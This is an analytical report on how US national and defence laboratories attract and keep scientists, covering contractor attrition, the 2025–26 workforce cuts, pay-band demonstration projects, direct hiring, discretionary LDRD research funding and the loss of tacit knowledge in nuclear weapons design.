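Averages for a whole site can also hide losses in small groups. One such group at Los Alamos is the criticality safety analysts, who work out how to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021), the laboratory had the 27 analysts it said it needed and assumed that 10% would leave each year, or fewer than three people. Department reviewers warned that more analysts might leave than the hiring plan allowed for. At a production site in Kansas City, GAO had earlier found high attrition among employees with less than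 five years of service. They may leave before the site has recovered the cost of training them.

### Why they leave or stay

Representatives of all six operators named limits on pay and benefits as a problem. Two said a remote location or a high cost of living made recruitment harder, and one mentioned local crime and the quality of schools. Classified work also makes it hard to offer as much remote work as other employers do, although nearly 4,000 of Sandia's roughly 14,000 employees had some arrangement for working off site.

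These are managers' views, and managers who want permission to pay more have a reason to stress pay. The operators run exit surveys, but NNSA did not ask for the results. GAO recommended that NNSA work out what information it needed and suggested exit surveys as one source.

Exit surveys would still be incomplete evidence. People who are leaving may give a polite reason, and a survey of leavers cannot show whether those who stayed had the same complaints. It would be better to ask current staff about outside offers and then track who accepts them. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell how far scientists stay for the mission, the chance to publish or the equipment. Some plausibly stay for the equipment. Livermore's National Ignition Facility was the first to produce more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered, and a scientist who wants to do that kind of experiment has few other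 places to go.

Weapons specialists may also stay because their skills have little value elsewhere. This is much less true of computing and AI staff, who can take most of what they know to a private company. The 2024 audit gives attrition rates only for whole sites, so a site losing 8% of its employees a year could be losing a far larger share of its machine-learning researchers. An AI laboratory on the same terms might not keep people as well as a weapons laboratory does.

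NNSA has not worked out how many more scientists its laboratories need, or in which fields. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) found that operators had estimated extra scientific and technical staff would cost $1.2 billion a year for 20 years. Officials regarded the estimates as unreliable, and the laboratories had interpreted the request for them in different ways. NNSA then published its plan for buildings and equipment without completing its plan for staff.

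### Cuts and layoffs in 2025 and 2026

One argument for contractor operation is that it protects scientists from sudden changes in government personnel policy. The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce tested this claim.

On 13 February 2025 the government dismissed about 300 of NNSA's federal employees, and soon afterwards it was rushing to rehire many of them (Flatoff 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*). It also offered federal employees *deferred resignation*, under which they agreed to leave but stayed on the payroll for some months. Neither measure applied to the operators' staff, but a White House official told Semafor in March 2025 that contractors, though "probably more useful" than a larger bureaucracy, would face the same search for waste.

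GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026) reports that NNSA's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and had fallen by 236 by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. Those who left included nuclear engineers and contract specialists. Most of the departures were retirements or resignations, and NNSA hired very few replacements. Some local offices lost a much larger share of their staff. The federal office responsible for clean-up at Los Alamos lost about 40% in two years, according to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *DOGE resignation program led to high nuclear cleanup vacancies* (2026), and 62% of its posts were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2025.

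The government shutdown that began in October 2025 also hit federal employees first. Defense Daily's *NNSA furloughs 80 Percent Of Workforce* reported that NNSA sent home about 1,400 people, or 80% of its staff, and kept 375 at work. Operators can continue during a shutdown until their money from earlier appropriations runs out. The immediate concern was Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee, two weapons plants that would run out of money before the other sites. Contractor staff are in some ways more exposed than federal employees when the money runs out, because the law that requires back pay for federal employees after a shutdown does not cover them.

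Contractor employment gave much less protection against budget cuts. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, which the department renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025, laid off 134 people in February 2026. It had already lost at least 114 in May 2025, according to CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* (2026). The laboratory's spokesperson attributed the February cuts to "existing and projected funding levels" and the department's priorities. The White House had proposed a 75% cut to the office that provides much of the laboratory's funding. Congress cut that office's budget by about 10%, but a termination letter cited budget uncertainty as one of the reasons.

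Layoffs elsewhere were smaller. Idaho National Laboratory dismissed probably fewer than 50 people, according to East Idaho News' *Another DOE contractor at INL reduces staff by about 50 employees* (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York laid off about 20 in July 2026. *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers* (MacGowan, 2026) linked this partly to the closing of the laboratory's main particle collider, an ordinary reason to need fewer people.

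| Workforce | Employer | Loss | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's federal staff | Government | 236 fewer employees, after any new hires | 11.9% |
| Clean-up office at Los Alamos | Government | Departures over two years | About 40% |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Operator | At least 248 layoffs in two rounds | About 7% |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory | Operator | About 20 layoffs | Under 1% |

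These figures are not strictly comparable, because the laboratories' numbers leave out people who resigned or retired and were not replaced, and the four workforces are not a representative sample. Still, the figures fit the view that the laboratories' staff depended more on what the government wanted to fund than on its policy towards public employees. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 (Department of Energy, 2025) proposed increasing funding for NNSA by 24.5% and cutting it by 13.9% for science and 37.3% for energy programmes. A weapons physicist therefore had better prospects than a solar-energy researcher, although both worked for contractors. It is unclear whether the weapons sites grew as a result, because official counts of their contractor staff published in 2026 range from about 59,000 to about 70,000 and do not seem to cover the same people.

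The loss of federal staff can also affect the laboratories indirectly, because federal officials approve the pay and benefits of laboratory employees. The NNSA branch that does this was already short of staff in 2024, and officials said the shortage was delaying decisions. According to *NNSA Williams* (Salem, 2026), the head of NNSA told Congress in April 2026 that the agency planned to hire about 100 people. That would replace fewer than half of the 236 it had lost, so operators may have to wait longer for permission to match a rival's offer.

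## Pay bands and direct hiring inside the civil service: the US defence laboratories

A government can also keep its scientists as civil servants but change their employment rules. The United States has done this since 1980 at a growing number of defence laboratories, which pay staff within wide bands and can hire many scientists without the usual competition. The National Research Council's *Improving the Recruitment, Retention, and Utilization of Federal Scientists and Engineers* (1993) describes such special authorities as a response to a system that had long struggled to compete for scarce talent because it emphasised internal equity.

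The legal starting point was the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which lets the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) waive many employment rules for a *personnel demonstration project*, a trial that has to be evaluated. According to GAO's *Human Capital* (2004), a project normally lasts five years, no more than ten can run at once, and agencies cannot waive the rules on leave, benefits, equal opportunity or appointment on merit.

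### The China Lake experiment

The Defense Department's first project began in July 1980 at two Navy laboratories, the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake, in the Mojave Desert, and the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego. Both had trouble recruiting good scientists and keeping the best ones. *Changing the Classification of Federal White-Collar Jobs* (Musell 1991), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, gives the fullest account. Two other Navy laboratories, in the Washington area and near Philadelphia, kept the old system and served as controls. All four did similar work, but China Lake's recruitment problems differed somewhat from those of the control laboratories because it was 150 miles from Los Angeles.

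Under the old system, a specialist compared each job with official standards and placed it in one of 18 grades, deciding, for example, whether an engineer's work belonged in grade 12 or 13. Most employees then moved up the steps within their grade by length of service. The two demonstration laboratories replaced this with five career paths, one of them for scientists, engineers and other professionals. Each path had a few pay bands covering at least two of the old grades, so a manager could raise an engineer's pay substantially without justifying a promotion.

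Raises came in two parts. Everyone rated "fully successful" or better received the general increase that other civil servants got each January. Managers distributed a separate pool of money according to performance, in place of the old step increases. At China Lake this pool was 2.4% of payroll, and the laboratory could spend a further 0.8% on one-off bonuses. Employees with poor ratings received half of the general increase or none of it. Because the bands rose every year, these employees could fall into a lower band without being formally demoted.

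By 2002 China Lake was using five numerical ratings. According to GAO, employees with the top rating who received a permanent performance raise got 5.3% on average, compared with 3.4% for the second rating and 1.8% for the third. On a salary of $80,000, the top rating's average raise was worth $2,800 a year more than the third's. An employee who reached the middle of a band needed one of the top two ratings to go higher.

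### What the evaluations found

OPM reported that the demonstration laboratories became better than the controls at filling vacancies and that candidates accepted their job offers more often. It thought higher starting salaries had contributed most. The average university grades of new junior professionals also rose slightly. But the laboratories had stepped up their recruiting at the same time, and Musell warns that it is hard to separate the two effects.

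Fewer people left the demonstration laboratories, including fewer of the best scientists:

| Annual turnover | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated scientists, engineers and other professionals, demonstration | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Top-rated scientists, engineers and other professionals, control | 6.7% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
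| All white-collar staff, demonstration | 8.5% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| All white-collar staff, control | 12.3% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 15.0% | 9.1% | 9.6% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. OPM had no turnover data from before the project, so the demonstration laboratories may already have had lower turnover. Between 1984 and 1989, turnover among top-rated professionals also fell by 22% at the control laboratories, compared with 13% at the demonstration laboratories. OPM did not account for employees' length of service, which strongly affects whether they leave.

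The Navy also hoped that weak performers would leave sooner. There is little evidence on whether they did, because managers rarely gave anyone a poor rating. In 1990 fewer than one in 200 employees at the demonstration laboratories were rated below "fully successful", and at China Lake in 2002 only six of almost 3,700 were. Pay bands let managers hold back a poor performer's salary, but managers rarely did so.

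Staff support for the project rose from 29% in 1979 to 73% in 1989 and was still 71% in 1998, according to OPM surveys reproduced in Government Executive's *Coming Together* (2003). Some of this increase may be due to turnover, since people who disliked the system could leave and later recruits had chosen to join it. Over the first ten years, job satisfaction among scientists and engineers rose from 76% to 81% at the demonstration laboratories and stayed at 73% at the control laboratories.

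GAO's *Federal Personnel* (1988) put the cost at about 1% of salaries a year, while OPM later estimated a total of 6% over almost 11 years, or roughly 0.5% a year. OPM attributed about two-thirds of the cost to the bands, which let people earn more than the top of their old grade, and the rest to performance pay. It also estimated that simpler job classification saved time worth 0.8% of payroll. Most of that was supervisors' time, which the laboratories could use for research but not to pay salaries.

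Nobody measured whether the laboratories did better research. OPM collected no data on productivity or the quality of the work, and GAO concluded in 1988 that the evidence did not support OPM's claim that the project had improved effectiveness, recruitment and retention. GAO accepted that the system was workable and that line managers could make sound personnel decisions, but recommended that OPM evaluate later projects more carefully. Congress had already extended the experiment by then, and it made the system permanent in 1994.

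### NIST's version and how a band works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, started its own project in January 1988 on instructions from Congress. The project covered about 3,000 staff in Maryland and Colorado, and Congress made it permanent in 1996. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, so NIST's rules now affect AI too. CAISI was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025.

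NIST has four career paths with five bands in each. GAO reported in 2004 that NIST divided each band into five intervals and allowed smaller maximum raises in the higher ones, so that salaries would not all rise to the top of the band. For scientists in band III, which replaced grades 11 and 12, the maximum performance raise was 15% in the lowest interval, 12% in the next and 7% in the other three.

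Suppose that band III runs from $80,000 to $130,000 in five equal intervals, and that NIST hires a physicist at $82,000. If she gets the largest possible raise every year, and ignoring general increases, her salary grows as follows:

| Year | Salary before the raise | Interval | Maximum raise | Salary after the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82,000 | 1 | 15% | $94,300 |
| 2 | $94,300 | 2 | 12% | $105,616 |
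| 3 | $105,616 | 3 | 7% | $113,009 |
| 4 | $113,009 | 4 | 7% | $120,920 |
| 5 | $120,920 | 5 | 7% | $129,384 |

She reaches the top of the band in about five years without a promotion. Moving to band IV would then raise her salary by at least another 6%, according to *Demonstration Project Features by Project*, an official summary of the trials. In the ordinary system, a grade's top salary is about 30% above its lowest, spread over nine steps, so her first step would have been worth only about $2,700. NIST could also have hired her at $110,000 if she had had a better offer from a company.

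Few people could rise this fast, because the money for raises is limited. If 20 scientists earn an average of $100,000 and the pool for raises is 2.4% of payroll, as it was at China Lake, their managers have $48,000 to distribute. The physicist's first raise of $12,300 would use about a quarter of that and leave the other 19 an average of less than $1,900 each. A laboratory can therefore use its bands to match outside offers for a few people, but not for a whole team without a larger budget.

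OPM's evaluation of NIST's first seven years found that some staff had received raises of up to 20% and that NIST had kept more of its high performers than a comparison group had. The share of NIST staff who thought pay had little to do with performance fell from 38% to 24%, but rose from 36% to 44% in the comparison group. Satisfaction with pay rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the system seems to have made pay feel more closely tied to performance without making staff much happier with what they earned.

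Average pay at NIST also grew faster, rising by 31.1% in the first five years compared with 21.9% in the comparison group, although the project was supposed to add nothing to costs. China Lake's gap over its first five years was smaller, at 31.6% to 27.7%. GAO cautioned that these averages cannot show whether total salary costs were higher. For example, NIST may have hired more senior people, which would raise its average pay under any system.

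### Extension to the defence laboratories

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1995 allowed the Secretary of Defense to run similar projects at laboratories designated Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratories. The Air Force Research Laboratory and two Army centres for aviation and missiles started theirs in 1997. The Navy's surface and undersea warfare centres followed in 1998 with a much larger project that covered almost 24,000 people.

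Some employees at the Navy centres objected in comments published in the Federal Register (1997). They said that many supervisors did not use their existing powers properly and should not get more control over people's pay. The Navy replied that OPM's experience at China Lake and elsewhere did not show that more discretion led to abuse. China Lake's safeguards include a second supervisor's review of every rating and a right to ask for reconsideration.

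Several laboratories changed the China Lake model so that raises depended on a person's current salary as well as performance. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, supervisors score each scientist's contribution and compare the score with a line showing what such a contribution should earn. A scientist can therefore get a larger raise than a better-paid colleague with the same score. The Naval Research Laboratory adopted a similar method. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of its staff whose pay matched their contribution by this measure rose from about 68% to 81%. However, this was the laboratory's assessment of itself, since its managers decided both the scores and the raises.

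The legal basis has changed little since. A 2019 notice in the Federal Register still relies on section 342(b) of the 1995 act, as amended, and describes the projects as "generally similar in nature" to the China Lake project. The notice also covers the laboratories named in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010 and any that the Secretary of Defense or Congress adds later. Congress moved authority over the projects to the department's research and engineering leadership in the act for fiscal year 2017.

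### Direct hiring

Pay bands do not shorten hiring. In ordinary competition, an agency must advertise the post, screen and rank the applicants, and give preference to eligible veterans. *Direct-hire authority* lets an agency skip some of these steps and appoint a qualified person it has found. Most agencies need OPM to agree that they face a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, but Congress has given the defence laboratories direct-hire powers of their own, which cover people with advanced degrees (2008), people with bachelor's degrees and veterans (both 2013), and students (2014).

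Some of these powers are capped. From fiscal year 2016, a laboratory could use them to hire bachelor's graduates numbering up to 6% of its scientific and engineering positions, and veterans numbering up to 3%. A laboratory with 1,000 such positions could appoint up to 60 graduates and 30 veterans under these powers.

GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2018) examined 15 defence laboratories, which made 11,562 scientific and technical hires in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The laboratories used their own direct-hire powers for 5,303 of these, or 46%, and the share rose from 38% in 2015 to about 54% in 2017. Ordinary competition accounted for about 5% of all the hires. In fiscal year 2017, the median direct hire took 80 days from the formal request to the first day at work, compared with 162.5 days for the median competitive hire.

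These figures allow only a loose comparison, because the two groups were different people hired for different jobs. Many direct hires were recent graduates, and only 122 people were hired through competition that year. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) nevertheless presented the figures as showing that direct hiring had cut the median time from 162.5 days to 80. The figures can also make direct hiring look slower than it was. If a laboratory offers a student a job in the autumn, for example, the count can run until the student graduates and starts work.

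Laboratory officials nonetheless praised the system. GAO surveyed 16 of them, and 15 said each of the three main direct-hire powers had helped them hire highly qualified people. Thirteen said flexible pay had also helped, choosing the strongest answer the survey offered. Some new recruits told GAO they could have earned more in industry but preferred the research.

Direct hiring left many other delays in place. Fifteen of the 16 officials said they had lost good candidates to private employers, who could make a firm offer at a careers fair. The laboratories often had to wait for a final university transcript, so theirs might be the only provisional offer among several a student received. Security clearance was another common problem, and one supervisor expected it to add six months to a year for two recruits. Personnel offices outside the laboratories also caused delays, including one that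 insisted candidates reformat their CVs, which laboratory officials found embarrassing.

*Defense Science and Technology* (2018), a broader GAO review published that December, found that the laboratories used most of their special powers but, as AIP reports, made fewer direct hires than the law allowed. This suggests that the quotas were not the main obstacle. The Defense Department had not evaluated whether direct hiring brought in better scientists, so the case for it rests mostly on speed and on the opinions of the officials who used it.

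### Limits that remain

Pay bands are still subject to the $197,200 cap, which does not apply to contractor-run laboratories. They therefore help least with the most sought-after specialists, because a wider band makes little difference once someone reaches the cap.

Laboratories also cannot always use a new power as soon as Congress grants it. The Defense Department first has to publish a notice in the Federal Register, and it took two and a half years to publish the one for the power to hire students. GAO blamed the delay on poor coordination between the offices responsible for laboratories and for personnel policy, and found that the department had set no deadlines for the stages of approval.

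The department can also replace a laboratory's pay system with a central one. It moved the San Diego laboratory's successor from the China Lake rules into the National Security Personnel System, a department-wide pay scheme. Congress abolished that scheme in 2009, and the laboratory had to prepare for another system.

Hiring freezes also affect direct hires. Thirteen of the 16 officials in GAO's survey said the 2017 freeze had hindered their hiring of highly qualified people. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, and the backlog continued after the freeze ended. The government froze civilian hiring again in January 2025.

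## Research money the laboratory may spend as it chooses

The Department of Energy's laboratories can spend a small share of their budgets on research they choose. This *laboratory-directed research and development* (LDRD) is meant to keep their science up to date, prepare them for new problems and help them attract good scientists. According to the department's *Legislative History*, a 1977 law let laboratories use "a reasonable amount" of their operating budgets for research suggested by employees, and some called this money "seed money". The department adopted the name LDRD in 1991.

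### How laboratories raise the money

Contractor-run laboratories fund LDRD by adding a charge to the cost of their other work, including work for other agencies. Congress gives them no separate budget for it. The Department of Energy's current order, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (5 August 2026), requires each laboratory to charge every programme the same rate. The laboratory calculates the charge on its operating and equipment budget, excluding LDRD itself and large building projects that Congress funds individually (line-item construction).

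Congress limits LDRD at contractor-run laboratories to 6% of the funds the department provides, under the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*. For the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed Research and Development Programs* instead requires the department to set aside for LDRD 5% to 7% of the funding it gives them for national security work. Both provisions were in force in April 2026.

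Suppose a laboratory has a total budget of $1 billion, including $100 million for line-item construction. The other $900 million has to cover both LDRD and the work that pays the charge. At a rate of 6%, that work costs $900 million ÷ 1.06, or $849.1 million, and LDRD receives 6% of this, or $50.9 million. This is about $9 million less than a simple 6% of the whole budget. Other rates give the following amounts:

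| Rate | Work that pays the charge | LDRD |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25% (average in fiscal year 2025) | $863.3 million | $36.7 million |
| 5% (minimum for weapons laboratories) | $857.1 million | $42.9 million |
| 6% (general maximum) | $849.1 million | $50.9 million |
| 7% (maximum for weapons laboratories) | $841.1 million | $58.9 million |

The two rows for weapons laboratories assume that all the money comes from the department for national security work.

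The laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The department's *Report on Laboratory Directed Research and Development at the DOE National Laboratories* (2024) put the total two years earlier at $872 million. The three weapons laboratories accounted for two-thirds of the 2025 spending, at rates between 5.5% and 5.9%. The other 14 averaged 2.9%, and Fermilab charged 0.74%, so the legal maximum makes little difference to most civilian laboratories. Their directors may keep the rate low because a higher charge leaves sponsors with less research for their money.

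### From idea to project

Los Alamos, for example, publishes an investment plan each year and then invites proposals. A physicist with an untested idea can ask for a "seedling" project of about $150,000 for 12 months. A more developed idea can get about $350,000 a year for three years through Exploratory Research. Directed Research supports larger teams with about $2 million a year each, but their proposals must fit priorities that the laboratory's managers helped set.

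Scientists and technical managers then review the proposals. At Livermore they spend a combined 3,000 hours judging the likely scientific impact, technical content and work plan, according to the laboratory's *Program Description*. Projects normally last no more than 36 months. Senior staff check on them periodically, and the laboratory sends the department a report at the end.

Berkeley Lab received 157 submissions for fiscal year 2025 and was funding 109 projects worth $27.5 million in January 2025, according to its *LDRD Program Announces FY25 Projects* (2025). The 109 may include projects continuing from earlier years, so these figures do not give a success rate.

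Individual scientists choose less of the research than the programme's name might suggest. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* gives this breakdown:

| Type of project at Los Alamos | Projects | Spending | Who chooses the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory Research | 193 | $57 million | Individual scientists and small teams |
| Directed Research | 46 | $81 million | Teams, within the laboratory's priorities |
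| Director's Initiatives | 19 | $49 million | Senior leaders |
| Postdoctoral, early-career and other projects | 184 | $40 million | Varies |

Exploratory Research, which the laboratory calls its most important channel for ideas from staff, gets a quarter of the money. Director's Initiatives get 22%, and they go through peer review but do not compete with other proposals. This may be reasonable, since a director may need to start work on an urgent problem quickly, but it means internal competition decides only part of the spending.

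The 2026 order also reduces the department's role. Under the previous rules, federal officials had to agree to each project before work began. Now the local federal office approves the laboratory's overall programme, and the laboratory must submit a plan for it at least every five years. Contracting officers still have to write the new order into each operating contract. The change should save time, but it removes a chance to stop an unsuitable project before the laboratory spends any money on it.

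### What the money may not pay for

Every project must be relevant to the missions of the department or of NNSA. The order also forbids a laboratory to use LDRD money to:

- replace or add to funding for a task that the department or another customer already pays for
- get around a spending limit that Congress or the department has set for a task
- start a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals, with some exceptions for joint research with companies
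- pay for line-item construction or for building design beyond the preliminary stage
- buy general-purpose equipment, unless the project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none readily available

Some restrictions depend on where the money came from. Under the U.S. Code, LDRD paid for with weapons funds must support the department's national security mission, and LDRD paid for with defence clean-up funds must support clean-up. A similar rule applies to money from the Department of Homeland Security.

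Section 219 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2009 gives the defence laboratories a comparable power. As amended, it lets directors use 2% to 4% of their laboratories' available funds. The share is smaller than at the weapons laboratories, but directors can also spend it on recruiting and training staff and on minor construction.

### What laboratories credit to the programme

The most striking claims for LDRD come from the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LDRD Performance Metrics* combines results from all three with those of the Nevada National Security Sites, which have a similar programme:

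| Fiscal year 2025 | Credited to discretionary research | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researchers supported | 922 | 59% |
| Postdocs who moved into permanent jobs | 106 | 65% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1,659 | 37% |
| US patents | 130 | 50% |

Discretionary research cost about 5.4% as much as the other work at these four institutions, so at first sight it seems very productive. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, makes the same argument with older data in *The Effectiveness of Laboratory Directed Research and Development*. It found that LDRD received about 6% of the three weapons laboratories' funding but produced 22% to 30% of their publications and 27% to 50% of their patents.

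These comparisons probably exaggerate the programme's effect. Much of a weapons laboratory's budget goes on classified work, engineering and security, which produce few papers. LDRD pays for the kind of research that scientists usually publish, and its researchers can use equipment that other programmes bought. LDRD would therefore probably produce more than its share of papers even if its scientists were no more productive than their colleagues.

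The counts also include people and results that LDRD only partly funded. Los Alamos counts postdocs as supported if they charge at least 10% of their working time to the programme. The laboratory says the patents and publications it credits to LDRD "would not exist without initial work funded by LDRD", but it has no comparison group to show this. Some of the scientists could have found another sponsor, or written different papers on another project. The patent figures also vary a lot from year to year because the numbers are small. LDRD's share of Los Alamos patents fell from 54% in fiscal year 2024 to 29% in 2025, when the laboratory credited it with nine of 31.

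The evidence on recruitment is mixed too. If LDRD support made postdocs more likely to stay, supported postdocs should make up a larger share of those hired than of all postdocs. Across the four institutions they did, making up 65% of those hired and 59% of all postdocs. But at Los Alamos they made up a smaller share of those hired than of all postdocs in every year from 2021 to 2025. In 2022, for example, they were 60% of all postdocs but 48% of those hired. This is a rough test, because postdocs hired in one year may have started several years earlier, and those with the most freedom may be more likely to want university careers. A better test would compare scientists whose proposals narrowly won funding with those whose proposals narrowly missed it, and follow both groups for several years.

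### The argument over a "tax"

Critics in Congress have called LDRD a tax on programmes that Congress approved for other purposes. The House Appropriations Committee objected in 2000 that laboratories took the money automatically from every programme, which put LDRD in a "completely protected funding category". Other research had to compete for funds each year. The committee wanted the department to request LDRD money openly in each part of its budget.

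Congress had already cut the limit from 6% to 4% for fiscal year 2000. The committee proposed keeping it at 4% the following year, which would have allowed about $200 million of LDRD instead of the $300 million the department had expected to spend. In the final agreement for fiscal year 2001, Congress restored the 6% limit but required an annual account of spending at each laboratory.

The limit rose to 8% in 2006 because Congress wanted LDRD projects to pay a share of the laboratories' general overhead without reducing the research. Congress returned the limit to 6% in 2014 and set the separate range for the weapons laboratories in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016. Laboratories may no longer charge general and administrative overhead to LDRD, so 6% now funds more research than it would if it also had to cover those costs.

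In 2003 the House committee accepted that discretionary research was "crucial to attracting and retaining scientific talent", but it objected that laboratory directors could pool defence and civilian funds, which Congress normally keeps apart, and that agencies outside the department had to pay the charge. These agencies had to acknowledge that LDRD benefited them and was consistent with the laws that provided their funds. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half of the agencies could reliably confirm that it met the legal requirement. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

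The objection about outside agencies seems stronger than the general complaint about a tax. Congress has repeatedly authorised LDRD and now requires a minimum at the weapons laboratories, so the department is hardly defying Congress by spending the money. But an agency that needs a particular laboratory has little power to refuse the charge. In fiscal year 2025 Sandia did $1.4 billion of work for customers outside the department, mostly the Defense Department. At Sandia's rate of 5.48%, those customers contributed about $77 million to LDRD.

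The department now tells other agencies how much LDRD they will pay for before they commit money to a project. The laboratories also review their projects each year and, for 2025, concluded that each group of customers got at least as much relevant research as it had paid for. This test is easy to pass because the laboratories do the review themselves and one project can be relevant to several missions. At Los Alamos, the amounts listed as benefiting each mission add up to far more than the LDRD budget.

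A GAO audit of the weapons laboratories, described in Exchange Monitor's *GAO*, found that LDRD paid for at least some of the time of 4,556 people in fiscal year 2015, or 16.2% of 28,143 positions. It paid for at least half the time of only 1,015 people, or 3.6% of positions. LDRD thus seems to give many scientists some time for their own research but to be the main source of pay for few of them. GAO regarded the supported positions as part of the laboratories' recruitment pipeline.

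### From discretionary research to a mission

Defenders also argue that LDRD prepares laboratories for work that no sponsor has yet asked for. One example is Kilopower, a small nuclear reactor for spacecraft that began with LDRD money at Los Alamos. NASA and NNSA developed it into a one-kilowatt test reactor called KRUSTY, which they ran in Nevada. Los Alamos describes it as the first new reactor concept the United States had designed, built and tested on the ground in more than 50 years. In 2020 the laboratory licensed the technology to Space Nuclear Power Corporation, which is to develop a hotter and lighter version with a research institute supported by the US Space Force.

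LDRD could pay for the early research, but the rules would have made it hard to pay for the whole reactor programme, so the idea needed a sponsor to go further. Kilopower is also a success that the laboratory chose to publicise, so it shows that discretionary research can lead to a mission, but not how often this happens.

LDRD has also funded work in computing. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists MFEM, a software library for scientific simulations developed at Livermore, among the LDRD investments that grew into larger programmes or capabilities. In fiscal year 2025 Los Alamos used a Director's Initiative to start testing AI across its missions. The project is meant to assess the risks of using AI in fields such as biosecurity, materials and energy, and to set up a process for testing systems and putting them into use. Director's Initiatives usually last only one or two years, so the laboratory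 may soon need a sponsor to continue the work.

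## Passing on knowledge that documents do not hold

Some of a laboratory's knowledge is in reports, drawings and computer programs that new staff can read. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, skill and judgement that people learn through practice and have not fully written down. For example, most cyclists could not explain how they balance. If the only people with a skill retire before anyone has learned it from them, the laboratory loses the skill even if its files are complete. This has been a particular worry at the American weapons laboratories since 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing. The scientists who had designed and tested weapons were getting older, and their successors would have no tests to learn from.

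### How weapons designers learn judgement

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that a long enough break in the work could partly "uninvent" the weapons. They studied the history of weapons programmes and interviewed nearly 50 current or retired laboratory staff between 1989 and 1991. The article was reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

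By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they did not think the programs contained most of the knowledge. One said that the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction of a weapon's explosive energy "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured value. Tests helped them correct the programs, but a test mostly gave an overall result, which a wrong model could also match. Designers therefore had to judge which parts of a program to trust, and whether an ageing component or a small change in manufacture would matter.

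New designers learned this judgement by running calculations, proposing designs and taking their results to senior colleagues who had seen their own predictions succeed or fail in tests. Interviewees thought a recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than 80. Another designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic" to write down.

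Production also depended on experience, because the specifications never covered everything and workers learned to fill the gaps. Parts often arrived with a nick or scratch, and discarding or fully testing them all would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers judged 150 to 200 such cases a month for each type of weapon.

### Whether weapons could be uninvented

If designers can pass on their judgement only by working with others, a break of about two generations would leave nobody to teach it. The drawings and some of the weapons might survive, but a new team would have to rediscover whatever the drawings left out. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore expected a revived programme to be more like reinventing the weapons than copying them.

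They found support in the early history of the bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mainly because practical engineering had proved much harder than the physicists expected. The Soviet Union then tried to copy an American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

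Iraq's programme is a later example. It collected the published research and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but it had no weapon by 1991. A lack of skilled people was one reason, though an Israeli air raid had also disabled its reactor in 1981.

There are several good objections to this argument. The interviewees had an interest in stressing their own judgement, since many were resisting a test ban that threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that the first tests of all the foreign programmes seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if the necessary skills are so local. Britain also took five years to reach its first test, a year longer than the Soviet Union took with documents alone, even though Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. But the Soviet programme had far greater priority and resources, so this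 comparison cannot isolate the value of personal contact.

Another objection comes from a 1960s experiment at Livermore, recounted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, which suggests that capable people can work out a basic design without a teacher. But they did not have to manufacture the weapon, or judge whether a sophisticated one would still work after 30 years in storage.

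MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a new programme would have advantages the first one lacked. Its scientists would know that the task was possible, and they could recruit people with related skills from civil nuclear power or conventional weapons work. A country content with a crude weapon might need less judgement than one maintaining an advanced arsenal. Their argument therefore supports the view that restarting a programme after a break would be slower and more expensive, but it does not show that it would be impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

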